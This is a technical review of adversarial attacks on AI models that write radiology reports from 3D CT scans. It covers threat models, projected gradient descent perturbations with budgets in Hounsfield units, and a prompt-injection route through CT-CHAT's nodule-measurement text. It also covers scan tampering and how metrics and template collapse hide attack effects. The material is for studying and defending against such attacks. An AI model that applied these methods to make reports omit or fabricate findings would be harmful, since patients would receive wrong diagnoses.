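# Adversarial robustness of vision-language models that write radiology reports from 3D CT scans

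## How CT report generators work and what an attack on one is

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce a stack of cross-sectional images of the body. A radiologist reads the stack and writes a report of about a page that lists what is normal, what is abnormal and what the abnormalities probably mean. In recent years, research groups have built AI models that take the whole stack as input and draft the report. These report generators are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and relate them or produce text.

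Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when someone alters the input to make the model fail. For a report generator, the failures of most concern are omission, where the report leaves out a real finding, and fabrication, where it describes a finding that is not there. Both can happen without an attack. *Decompose and Describe* (2026) notes that medical VLMs often omit diagnostic findings when reporting on ordinary scans, so anyone measuring an attack's effect has to subtract the errors the model would have made without it.

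### From scanner to report

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how strongly the body weakens them. A computer uses these measurements to reconstruct a three-dimensional array of numbers called the CT volume. Each cell of the array is a voxel, the counterpart of a pixel. Its value is in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of CT brightness on which water is 0 and air is about -1000. Lung tissue is mostly air, so its values are far below zero, while those of dense bone are several hundred units above zero.

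These arrays are large. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2024) introduced CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs whose volumes average 304.7 slices. About two thirds of the volumes have slices of 512 by 512 voxels, and at that size a volume of average length contains about 80 million voxels. One examination can also yield several volumes, because hospitals reconstruct the same measurements with a sharper filter for the lungs and a smoother one for the tissue between them.

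NV-Reason-CT, a chest and abdomen model (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, *NV-Reason-CT*, 2026), is a current example of how software prepares a scan. The software first resamples the volume so that every voxel is a cube 2 mm wide. It then finds the lungs by looking for air enclosed by the body, which it accepts as lung if there is at least 250 mL, and crops the scan to a cube of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels around them, about 7.1 million in total. Finally, it clips values below -1000 HU to -1000 and values above 1000 HU to 1000, then divides by 1000 so that every voxel is between -1 and 1.

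A 3D encoder, here a vision transformer, turns the cube into vectors. It divides the cube into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, with each block 16 mm wide, and represents each block as a vector of 864 numbers. Its attention layers then add information from the other blocks to each vector. The result is a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 vectors, called visual tokens, each of which represents part of the scan. A small network, the projector, converts each token into 2,560 numbers, the format that the language model (Qwen3.5-4B) uses for words. The tokens keep their depth, height and width coordinates, which should help the model distinguish the left kidney from the right.

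The language model now has the visual tokens and an instruction such as a request for a chest report, and it writes the report one word or word fragment at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next fragment. For a scan $x$, an instruction $q$ and a report $y$ made of fragments $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole report is

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

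Each fragment depends on those before it. "No pleural effusion" and "Small pleural effusion" differ only in the first word, and once the model has written "No", the rest of the sentence mostly follows. A change to the scan can therefore reverse a finding by altering only a few words of the report.

Training influences which words the model chooses. Myronenko and colleagues first trained the model to give high probability to reference answers, then used reinforcement learning, which samples several reports per scan and rewards the better ones. Agreement between the model's list of findings and the reference list earns up to 2.0 points. Headings, their order and a numbered impression earn up to 0.5, whether or not the text is clinically correct. An incorrect report will therefore probably still look like a proper one, though this is an inference from the reward and nobody has measured it under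 attack. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes template collapse, in which generators that learn by next-word prediction from few, mostly normal examples can drift towards stock normal sentences. If a model has this tendency, an attacker should find it easier to make it omit a finding than fabricate one, though this is also an inference.

### What other designs pass to the language model

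NV-Reason-CT is unusual in passing every visual token to its language model. CT-CHAT, the chest model that Hamamci and colleagues built on CT-RATE, divides a volume of 480 × 480 × 240 voxels into blocks of 20 × 20 × 10, which also gives a 24 × 24 × 24 grid. It then compresses the grid into 256 tokens, a reduction of 54 to 1. Other systems compress more, and Myronenko and colleagues describe one, Jolia, that gives its language model a single token for the entire scan.

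How much information is lost in this compression depends on the method. *Argus* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on chest CT. Averaging neighbouring tokens lost spatial detail, and compressing all of them into 64 learned summaries lost more. Rearranging the tokens into fewer, longer ones discards nothing, and it gave the best results. However, an encoder that passes on long vectors may use little of their capacity. *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (2026) examined CT-CLIP, the encoder inside CT-CHAT, which summarises a scan in 512 dimensions. Two of the 512 principal components (the independent directions in which the summaries vary) held 90% of the variance. A larger language model brought no measurable improvement, which suggests that the bottleneck is on the image side.

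Some generators classify or segment the scan before writing the report. *CT-AGRG* (2024) runs a classifier for 18 abnormalities, and a small language model writes a sentence only about those the classifier detects. To make the report omit an abnormality, an attacker would need to push one score below its threshold. HKUST Smart Lab's *Reg2RG* segments the chest into organs and feeds the language model separate features for each region, along with features of the whole scan. This might confine the effect of a local change to one paragraph of the report, but an attacker could also target the segmentation model. No experiment in either paper tests these possibilities.

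Most of these models learned from the same few public datasets. CT-RATE contains 25,692 non-contrast chest scans from 21,304 patients at one Istanbul hospital, each with its report and labels for 18 abnormalities. *RadGenome-Chest CT* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added organ outlines in 197 categories to CT-RATE and linked 665,000 pieces of report text to the regions they describe. For the abdomen, *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) released both a model and a dataset of 25,494 scans with reports from Stanford. Some models also share components. The encoder of NV-Reason-CT began as a copy of COLIPRI, an encoder trained on CT-RATE, and the report generator Astra uses Merlin's encoder. Shared data and components could help an attack computed on one model work on another, but the sharing alone does not establish that it will.

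### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A description of an attack on a report generator needs to specify all three, because a result for one combination may not apply to another.

The attacker's goal is a wrong report. Stealing patient data and shutting the system down are different kinds of attack. The goal can be loose, such as any loss of accuracy, or specific, such as removing a nodule, adding a haemorrhage or producing an exact text. Chang and colleagues give plausible motives for both adding and removing findings. A dishonest clinician might want a finding that justifies an unnecessary procedure, and a patient might want a stigmatised or inconvenient diagnosis to disappear.

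An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, which includes its internal parameters, to black-box access, which includes only its outputs. An attacker with partial knowledge might know the model family or the preprocessing and develop the attack on a substitute model. White-box access to research models is easy to get, since NVIDIA's group and Hamamci's group have both put their weights online. To attack a hospital's commercial system, an attacker would probably compute the change to the scan on a public model and hope that it also works on the hospital's, which is called a transfer attack.

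An attacker's position affects what they can change. Chang and colleagues asked 106 US healthcare workers how feasible various actions were for various people. For altering the data that an AI system receives, cybercriminals got a mean rating of 5.18, healthcare practitioners 4.58, cloud providers 4.53 and patients 2.40. For direct access to a model's parameters, cybercriminals got 4.94 and practitioners 3.25. Respondents therefore thought it more feasible for practitioners to alter the data than to access the parameters. These are opinions, and relatively few respondents reported AI use in medical imaging. Still, the ratings suggest that a white-box attack would be difficult for a lone insider unless the hospital runs a model that anyone can download, and getting into the hospital's network is a separate problem.

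### Four kinds of altered input

Writers on this subject use "attack" and "robustness" to mean at least four different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, optimised to make the model fail. It may alter every voxel and need not resemble anything anatomical. Its defining feature is that the attacker finds it using the model itself or a substitute model.

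Ordinary image degradation happens without anyone trying to mislead the model, as when a low radiation dose makes a scan noisier, a patient moves, or a technician exports thick slices although thin ones existed. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by running their generator on volumes assembled from screenshots, which had grey levels from 0 to 255 instead of HU and no true information between slices. Astra still scored highest of the models compared, which they interpret as resilience. That is fair up to a point, but all the models received the same screenshots, so the test shows that Astra kept its lead without showing how much the screenshots reduced its accuracy. The test also didn't search for the damage that would hurt Astra most. A model can cope well with random noise and still fail under a much fainter pattern chosen by an optimiser.

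Tampering with anatomy means adding a lesion to a scan or removing one, by hand or with a generative model. The change is large, often hundreds of HU, but confined to a small region and meant to look real. If an inserted tumour looks real, a generator that reports it has in one sense described the image correctly, and a radiologist may be deceived too. By contrast, a radiologist who looks at an adversarially perturbed scan should still see the true anatomy if the perturbation is small enough.

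An attacker can leave the scan unchanged and manipulate the text a VLM receives, either by rewriting its instructions or by hiding an instruction in a document that the system retrieves (prompt injection). CT report generators have a similar weakness. In one configuration of CT-CHAT, software measures the lung nodules and writes their number, lobe, diameter and volume into the prompt as text. Hamamci and colleagues found that this markedly improved the reports. The model therefore presumably relies on those lines, and a false nodule count typed into them would reach the language model without any image processing. Hamamci and colleagues did not test how often the model would follow the text when it conflicts with the scan.

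### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It makes many small changes to the scan, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and after each one trims the total so that it stays within a limit. One step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left( \nabla_{x} L(x^{(k)}, q, y) \right) \right).$$

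Here $x^{(k)}$ is the scan after $k$ steps, starting from the original $x$ or a random point near it, and $q$ is the instruction. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model does. A natural choice is the negative logarithm of $p(y \mid x, q)$, where $y$ is now the correct report, so the loss rises as the correct report becomes less probable. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each voxel, how fast the loss would rise if that voxel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or -1, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much each voxel's brightness changes.

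The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest change that the attack may make to any voxel. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ enforces this budget by moving any voxel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. It also keeps every voxel inside the range that the model accepts. With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a voxel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit in four steps. Attackers usually run more steps, because the gradient changes as the scan changes.

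An attack that raises the loss over the whole report can leave the one sentence about a tumour unchanged, because most of the report's words are headings and normal findings, and disturbing their wording can be enough to raise the loss. An attacker who wants the model to write a particular report lowers the loss on that text instead.

PGD needs the gradient, which requires white-box access. Without that access, an attacker could in principle estimate the gradient by brightening one voxel at a time and observing how the output changes, but for NV-Reason-CT's input this would take about 7.1 million queries for a single step. Practical black-box attacks have to search among far fewer patterns or use a gradient from another model.

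### What a budget means in Hounsfield units

The habit of writing budgets as fractions of 255 comes from photographs, where each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and 4/255 means four levels. CT has no such levels, so the meaning depends on the rescaling. Merlin maps the range from -1000 to 1000 HU onto 0 to 1. One unit then spans 2000 HU, and

$$\frac{4}{255} \times 2000 \approx 31 \text{ HU}.$$

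NV-Reason-CT uses the same HU range but maps it onto -1 to 1, so one unit spans 1000 HU and the same budget allows a change of only 16 HU. For CT-AGRG, which clips values above 200 HU, the budget allows a change of about 9 HU.

| Model | Described by | HU range kept | Rescaled to | 4/255 in HU | Voxels in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Blankemeier and colleagues | -1000 to 1000 | 0 to 1 | 31 | 8.0 million |
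| Argus, high resolution | Liu and colleagues | -1000 to 1000 | 0 to 1 | 31 | 67.1 million |
| CT-CHAT | Hamamci and colleagues | -1000 to 1000 | -1 to 1 | 16 | 55.3 million |
| NV-Reason-CT | Myronenko and colleagues | -1000 to 1000 | -1 to 1 | 16 | 7.1 million |
| CT-AGRG | *CT-AGRG* | -1000 to 200 | -1 to 1 | 9 | 55.3 million |

If an attack paper gives epsilon but not how the scan intensities were rescaled, readers can't tell whether the perturbation limit was 9 HU or 31 HU.

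The 31 HU budget is a little over a fifth of the difference between fat, at roughly -100 HU, and soft tissue, at roughly 40 HU, so it is too small to turn one into the other. Noise in a routine soft-tissue reconstruction has a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 HU, and thin, sharp lung images are noisier. These are rule-of-thumb values that vary with dose, slice thickness and patient size. PGD tends to push many voxels to the limit, so a 31 HU attack may well add more noise than the scanner did, while a 9 or 16 HU attack could pass for ordinary noise.

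A perturbation's visibility also depends on the display. Radiologists view CT through a window, a band of HU stretched over the screen's full range from black to white. A change of 31 HU covers about 20 of 256 grey levels in a soft-tissue window 400 HU wide, but only about five in a lung window 1500 HU wide. The same perturbation might therefore be visible in the soft-tissue window but not in the lung window, though only a test with radiologists could show whether they would notice it.

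### What a volume changes

Attack methods were developed largely on photographs, which are commonly input at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. NV-Reason-CT takes 47 times as many and CT-CHAT 367 times. A simple model shows why input size could matter. Suppose that a weighted sum of $n$ voxel values decides whether the report mentions a nodule. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ in each voxel partly cancels out, so its effect on the sum grows with $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of that voxel's weight avoids this cancellation, so the effect grows with $n$. If the weights are of similar size, the attack changes the sum about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as noise of equal strength, or roughly 2,700 times as much for NV-Reason-CT's 7.1 million voxels.

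The figure gives a rough intuition but doesn't predict results for real encoders, which are not weighted sums. It also assumes that every voxel in the chest affects whether the model finds a nodule. If only one block of 512 voxels did, the advantage would drop to about 23. The influence of distant tissue on a local finding may therefore matter more than the voxel count, but no study cited so far has measured how either affects an attack.

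Compressing a scan into tokens could help either the attacker or the defender. Averaging the tokens should cancel out part of a scattered perturbation. But an encoder that puts 90% of its variance into two directions might let an attacker change the description of the entire scan by altering either one.

Small lesions are a clearer concern. A round nodule 6 mm across fills about 250 voxels at the average resolution of CT-RATE. After resampling to 2 mm, it fills about 14 voxels in a block of 512 that becomes one token. Liu and colleagues warn that downsampling can hide subtle abnormalities even without an attack. Because so few voxels represent the nodule, an attack would probably erase it more easily than a large effusion, which spreads over many tokens.

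Published attacks often alter the array that goes into the encoder, but someone tampering with a hospital's files has to alter the original scan, which the software then resamples, crops and clips. These steps may remove fine voxel-by-voxel patterns. However, resampling by interpolation is weighted averaging, so an attacker who knows the preprocessing can backpropagate the gradient through it and design a change that accounts for it. Files also store whole numbers, which rounds off changes of a fraction of a unit but has little effect on an attack with a budget of 16 units.

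A defender can check a CT scan for continuity between slices, which is impossible with a single photograph. Vessels, airways and organ borders continue from one slice to the next, but the PGD formula doesn't require a perturbation to do so. Software that compares each slice with those above and below it should therefore easily detect a change confined to one slice. An attacker who expects this check can add a penalty for abrupt changes between slices to the loss, but this leaves less freedom in choosing the perturbation. Experiments are needed to show whether enough freedom remains for the attack to work. The generators described here include no such check, and Astra's screenshot test suggests that a generator can still write reports when continuity between slices is poor.

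## How report accuracy and robustness are measured

To measure an attack's effect, researchers score the reports generated from the original and altered scans and compare the two scores. If the score doesn't reflect clinical errors, it won't reveal an attack that causes them. Most scores measure how closely the generated report matches the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same scan.

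### Word overlap

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the generated report's words, or runs of two to four words, also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the balanced version of the score is

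$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}.$$

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure word overlap, so they can score a wrong report above a correct one. Suppose a radiologist writes, "There is no pleural effusion. There is a nodule in the right upper lobe." A generator writes, "There is a pleural effusion. There is no nodule in the right upper lobe." This report describes fluid around the lung that is not there and misses the nodule. But it contains the same 14 words as the radiologist's report, so the single-word version of BLEU gives it the maximum score of 1.0. Only "no" and "a" have swapped places, which leaves 12 words in order and a ROUGE-L of 24/28, or 0.86. A second generator writes, "Right upper lobe nodule. Pleural spaces are clear of fluid." This is correct, but only three words match in order, so its ROUGE-L is 6/24, or 0.25.

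*DiffVP* (2026), which describes a CT report generator, cites this weakness as a reason to add scores based on diagnoses. In *CT-FineBench*, Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured it on full reports by having a language model edit the CT-RATE reference reports in two ways. One set of edits kept most of the wording but introduced errors in details such as a lesion's location or size, while the other changed the wording but kept every fact. The reports with errors averaged 75.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and the accurate rewrites averaged 34.3. Reports generated by CT-CHAT scored 35.6, slightly higher than the accurate rewrites.

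An overlap score may barely change when an attack reverses a diagnosis, but fall a lot when an attack changes only the phrasing.

### Labels and the CRG score

Clinical F1 ignores wording. A classifier, often one called RadBERT, reads both reports and marks each of CT-RATE's 18 abnormalities as present or absent. For abnormality $c$, the true positives $TP_c$ are the cases where both reports have it, the false positives $FP_c$ those where only the generated report does, and the false negatives $FN_c$ those where only the reference does. Precision is the share of reported abnormalities that are correct, and recall is the share of real ones that the report includes. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each abnormality and then averages over all 18, so that a rare abnormality counts as much as a common one:

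$$F_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP_c + FN_c)}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \cdots + F_{18}}{18}.$$

The classifier itself seems reliable. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* compared RadBERT's labels for 60 reference reports with those of three language models, and RadBERT agreed with each model on about 98% of the labels. A larger problem is that the labels cover little of a report's content. They don't record which lung a nodule is in, so a report that names the wrong lung still gets full credit for the nodule.

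Published F1 values are also hard to compare. The original F1 for CT-CLIP, CT-CHAT's encoder, was 0.7069, but Myronenko and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.3976 when they ran the same released model. The original calculation also counted correct "absent" labels, which are the majority, and used a separate threshold for each abnormality. Such a difference in method could easily hide or imitate the effect of an attack, so clean and attacked scores need to be calculated the same way.

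*CRG Score* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that leaves out correct "absent" labels. Its test set had 54,702 labels, of which 10,535 were positive, so a generator that called everything normal would have a higher plain accuracy (81%) than CT-CHAT (79%).

Let $T$ be the number of labels and $A$ the number of positive ones. CRG gives each true positive a reward of $w$, each false negative a penalty of $w$ and each false positive a penalty of 1:

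$$w = \frac{T-A}{2A}, \qquad s = w\,(TP - FN) - FP, \qquad \text{CRG} = \frac{wA}{2wA - s}.$$

A perfect set of reports has $s = wA$ and a CRG of 1. With this weight, the two useless strategies of calling everything normal and calling everything abnormal both give $s = -wA$ and a CRG of 1/3. For CT-CHAT, with 2,224 true positives, 8,311 false negatives and 3,081 false positives, $w$ is about 2.10 and the CRG is 0.368.

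Hamamci and colleagues argue that a score should penalise a missed abnormality more where abnormalities are rare, and shouldn't reward a generator for reporting no abnormalities or listing all of them. They also object to GREEN, a score that uses a language model, because it was trained on X-ray reports and generalises poorly to CT. Their score, CRG, works with labels from any language model and could serve as a training reward. They acknowledge evaluating it only on the 18 yes-or-no labels.

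CRG's scale is awkward for measuring attacks. If an attack turned every CT-CHAT report into a normal one, all 2,224 correct findings would disappear, but CRG would fall only from 0.368 to 0.333. The weight $w$ also depends on the test set. When more than a third of the labels are positive, $w$ is below 1 and a missed abnormality lowers the score less than a false alarm does. CRG scores from an attack study of only patients with many findings are therefore on a different scale from scores on all of a hospital's scans.

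### Matching individual findings

RadGraph, developed for chest X-ray reports, extracts anatomical structures, observations and the relations between them from the generated and reference reports, then scores how well the two sets agree. GREEN, a language model trained on GPT-4's judgments, counts clinically significant errors in six categories and describes each error in words.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparison into steps that a person can check. A language model first extracts every finding from both reports, including normal ones, and notes each finding's side, size and urgency. It then pairs findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair, so the contradiction counts as one error rather than as an omission plus a fabrication. Finally, rules and the language model grade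 each pair on ten attributes, such as location and severity.

The main result is the number of significant errors per report, counting only errors about findings that need at least follow-up. RadMatch divides these errors into findings that the generated report misses or contradicts, and claims that the reference report doesn't support. This roughly separates omissions from fabrications, which a study of attacks needs to do.

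Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch by having radiologists count the errors in 300 edited CT reports, with two reading each report. They measured agreement with the radiologists' counts using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. RadMatch's count of significant errors scored 0.45, compared with 0.16 for GREEN and 0.06 for ROUGE-L. The radiologists' agreement with one another was only 0.40, so part of the difficulty is deciding which errors are significant. In a separate review, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted but agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings.

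Asking the same language model for the number of significant errors worked about as well, at 0.42, but RadMatch also records which findings caused each error. Its counts vary slightly between runs, and Corbière and colleagues treat a change of less than about 0.06 in the average number of errors per report as noise. A study that claims a smaller effect from an attack would need repeated runs to support it.

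### A stress test of the scores

In *CTEST-METRIC*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing scores and proposed no new ones. They built seven report generators on the CT-CLIP encoder, each with a different language model, and trained them on CT-RATE.

In the rephrasing test, a language model reworded the generated reports while trying to preserve their meaning, so a good metric should have given the same score. Scores on text-similarity metrics fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. RadGraph scores were even less stable, changing by between -42% and +69%. GREEN and CRG scores changed least.

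For the error test, Sharma and colleagues planted one, two or many factual errors in reference reports and compared them with the originals. Relative to a perfect match, GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with many, while RadGraph fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40. BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of words, fell by only about 0.02 even with many errors. A single error hardly changed most of the scores, which matters because a targeted attack may aim to change only one finding.

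The last test compared the scores with expert ratings on 175 reports, the 25 from each generator on which the scores disagreed most. GREEN had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the expert ratings, RadGraph had 0.53, and the text-similarity scores had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG's correlation was negative, so it tended to rank reports in the opposite order from the experts. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on labels, which makes it stable under rephrasing but means it does not capture much of what experts judge.

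This criticism is serious, but the test may have been unfair to CRG. Hamamci and colleagues designed CRG to pool labels over a whole test set, while Sharma and colleagues scored individual patients and do not explain how they set the weights. For a patient with no abnormalities, $A$ is zero and the formula is undefined. Choosing the cases where scores disagree most also tends to select those where an unusual score differs from the rest. Only two reviewers rated the reports, and nobody independently checked the language model's edits.

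Other studies have not reproduced GREEN's good result. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between GREEN and two experts' ratings of 100 CT-CHAT reports, and GREEN also did far worse than RadMatch in the RadMatch comparison. On abdominal reports, correct rewrites of the references averaged 17.6 out of 100 on GREEN, while the Merlin model's reports averaged 30.2. One possible explanation is that GREEN can tell a terrible report from a good one but is poor at ranking reports of similar quality. The results for the newer scores also call for some caution, because Yuan and colleagues and Corbière and colleagues were each presenting a new score and each found that their own did best on most comparisons.

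No single score seems reliable enough to use alone. When an attack targets one finding, recall and precision for that finding measure the effect most directly. RadMatch or a radiologist can check the details that labels leave out.

### How accurate the generators are without an attack

Corbière and colleagues also used RadMatch to compare 13 CT models with a fixed normal template, a report containing only normal statements that they submitted for every patient without using the scan. Only two of the 11 models run on CT-RATE beat the template.

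| Report source, CT-RATE | Significant errors per report | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated | Recall of significant findings | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 38% | 0.250 |
| nnFoundationViT | 1.91 | 1.34 | 0.57 | 36% | 0.398 |
| Empty report | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Normal template | 2.11 | 1.85 | 0.26 | 12% | 0.448 |
| CT-CHAT | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.47 | 15% | 0.347 |
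| Reg2RG | 2.76 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 14% | 0.268 |
| BTB3D | 3.86 | 1.81 | 2.05 | 14% | 0.299 |

The template's recall is above zero because a significant finding can be negative, such as the absence of the disease the doctor suspected. NV-Reason-CT made the fewest errors but has the lowest ROUGE-L of any generator in the table, while the template has the highest of all. The template also has the highest GREEN and RadGraph scores on CT-RATE.

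The other three datasets were harder. Out of 41 combinations of model and dataset, 38 did significantly worse than the template, and no model beat it on abdominal scans. Most models found few real abnormalities and reported more false ones than real ones. Some of these false findings seem to have little to do with the scan. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, in 57% of the CT-RATE patients whose reference reports mention it and in 49% of the others. For 86% of the patients whose reference reports describe a prostate, Merlin reported that the uterus had been removed. If Merlin reports a false hysterectomy after an attack, the error therefore can't be attributed to the attack.

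The template comparison assumes that the radiologist's report is complete and that a false alarm is as bad as a missed finding. But a radiologist may have left out something that a generator correctly reported, which RadMatch would count as an error, and many clinicians would rather have a false alarm than a miss. If a false alarm counts half as much as a miss, seven of the 41 combinations beat the template instead of two, which is still a small minority.

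NV-Reason-CT also has the best label-based result, a macro-F1 of 0.592, which Myronenko and colleagues obtained by extracting labels from its CT-RATE reports. This looks better than its 38% recall under RadMatch because the labels cover only 18 abnormalities and require no details. Corbière and colleagues found that the model rarely states the size of a finding, and that its recall drops to about 20% for findings that the radiologist measured.

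### Template collapse

Report generators also tend to describe scans as normal. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* tested four generators on CT-RATE: CT-CHAT, Reg2RG, the general medical model Hulu-Med, and SAMF, which combines features of single slices with features of the whole volume. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.097 to 0.194. Average recall was between 0% and 9% for the rarest quarter of the abnormalities, compared with 19% to 30% for the most common quarter. Neither SAMF nor Reg2RG reported fluid around the heart in any of the 112 patients who had it, and CT-CHAT reported it in only one.

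CT-CHAT wrote the same normal report for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%), and SAMF did so for 20.8%. The radiologists' most common report covered 0.8%. Repetition doesn't explain all the errors, because more than 95% of the reports by Reg2RG and Hulu-Med were unique, yet both were about as inaccurate as CT-CHAT. They seem to have varied the wording without describing the patients more accurately.

The way a model chooses its words can make repetition much worse, and the more repetitive reports can still get a higher BERTScore. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) studied a chest X-ray model rather than a CT one. When the model always picked the most probable next word, only 0.3% of its reports were unique and BERTScore was 0.78. With moderate random sampling, 97% were unique and BERTScore fell to 0.73.

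CLarGen is a system designed to reduce template collapse, built by the researchers who described the problem in CT. An image encoder and a small classifier first estimate a probability for each of the 18 abnormalities. CLarGen then searches the training reports for five that resemble the scan and together cover the predicted abnormalities. A medical language model, MedGemma-27B, writes the new report without receiving the image, using the predicted labels, the five examples and basic facts about the patient, such as age and sex.

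CLarGen reached a macro-F1 of 0.486, with almost equal recall for rare and common abnormalities (63% and 62%). Its ROUGE-L was lower than CT-CHAT's, at 0.298 against 0.382. The gain in recall came with more false alarms. In one analysis, CLarGen averaged 5.25 abnormalities per report, compared with 3.43 in the reference reports, and it repeated 84% of its classifier's false positives. The RadMatch comparison, in which false alarms largely determined the ranking, did not include CLarGen.

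A further experiment with three image encoders of increasing quality suggests why collapse happens. With a simple classifier on top, macro-F1 rose from 0.385 to 0.512. With a language model trained on next-word prediction, it stayed between 0.184 and 0.193, so better image features made little difference to the text. This complicates the earlier evidence from *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* that the image side is the limit. Both could be true if CT-CLIP's features are poor and next-word training also fails to use good ones.

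The CLarGen researchers conclude that a reliable generator needs to detect abnormalities explicitly before it writes. NV-Reason-CT is at least a partial counterexample. It has no separate classifier, yet its macro-F1 is higher than CLarGen's, though the two evaluations used different sets of scans. Its training did, however, include rewards for correct findings. CLarGen's 18 probabilities are an obvious target for an attacker, but the researchers did not test what happens when someone manipulates them.

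### Measuring the damage from an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the intended failure occurs, and it depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. For example, a generator given 100 scans that each show a nodule might report 40 of the nodules before an attack, and only 10 of those 40 and no others after it. Recall falls by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 10%. The success rate is 75% among the 40 scans where the attack had a correct finding to remove, because it removed 30 of them. The attacked reports omit the nodule in 90% of all cases, but in 60 of those 90 cases the original report omitted it too.

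Overall recall doesn't show how many individual findings changed. If the attack removed 35 of the 40 correct findings but added 5 others, recall would still be 10%, but the success rate would be 88%. Researchers therefore need to track each scan individually. They also need enough correct findings before the attack to estimate the success rate precisely. With only 40, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate of 75% runs from about 60% to 86%. CT-CHAT correctly reported fluid around the heart in only one of 112 scans, so an omission attack could remove at most one such finding.

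Measuring fabrication requires scans that don't show the finding. If we add 100 scans without a nodule and the generator wrongly reports a nodule in 8 of them, precision is 40/48, or 83%, and F1 for nodules is 0.54. If an attacker then makes the generator report a nodule on all 200 scans, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 50%, but F1 rises to 0.67, even though the reports no longer carry any information about nodules. Separate rates show the damage, with omission falling from 60% to 0% and fabrication rising from 8% to 100%.

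A generator that samples its words can write different reports for the same unaltered scan, so some of the difference between a clean report and an attacked one may not come from the attack. Repeated runs on the clean scan are needed to measure this variation. Random noise with the same perturbation budget is another useful control. If the noise damages the reports as much as the optimised perturbation does, the model is fragile, but optimising the perturbation did not make the attack more effective.

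An attack study also has to show how much the scan changed. Besides the budget in HU, studies often give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures the overall change in decibels. A higher value means more similar images:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{R}{\text{RMSE}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of brightness values, and RMSE is the square root of the mean squared change per voxel. If every voxel changes by 16 HU, PSNR is 42 decibels for a range of 2000 HU but 28 decibels for a soft-tissue window of 400 HU, so a PSNR value is hard to interpret without its range. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images, and a value of 1 means that the images are identical.

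Both measures average over the image, so they are a poor guide to clinical importance. Erasing a 6 mm nodule by lowering about 250 voxels by 800 HU in a volume of 80 million gives a PSNR of 63 decibels over the full 2000 HU range. By this measure, the scan without its nodule is much closer to the original than the scan with faint noise everywhere. A high similarity value can support the claim that a perturbation is faint, but a radiologist must judge whether the anatomy is intact.

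### The report that never changes

A program that ignores the scan and prints the normal template for every patient would be perfectly robust by the usual measures of degradation. No perturbation can change its output, so its recall, precision and ROUGE-L do not fall under attack, and an omission attack never succeeds because there are no reported abnormalities to remove. On CT-RATE, the program would also rank first on ROUGE-L, RadGraph and GREEN before any attack, but last on label-based F1. Someone who looked only at one of the first three scores and its drop under attack would therefore choose a program that is useless to any patient with a disease.

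Template collapse leaves some real generators with little recall for an attack to reduce. In the template-collapse study, CT-CHAT's average recall was 16%, so no attack could lower it by more than 16 points. CLarGen's was 65%. If an attack took 30 points from CLarGen and none from CT-CHAT, comparing the drops alone would favour CT-CHAT, even though CLarGen would still find about twice as many of the abnormalities, with recall under attack of 35% against 16%.

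## Attack experiments on CT report generators

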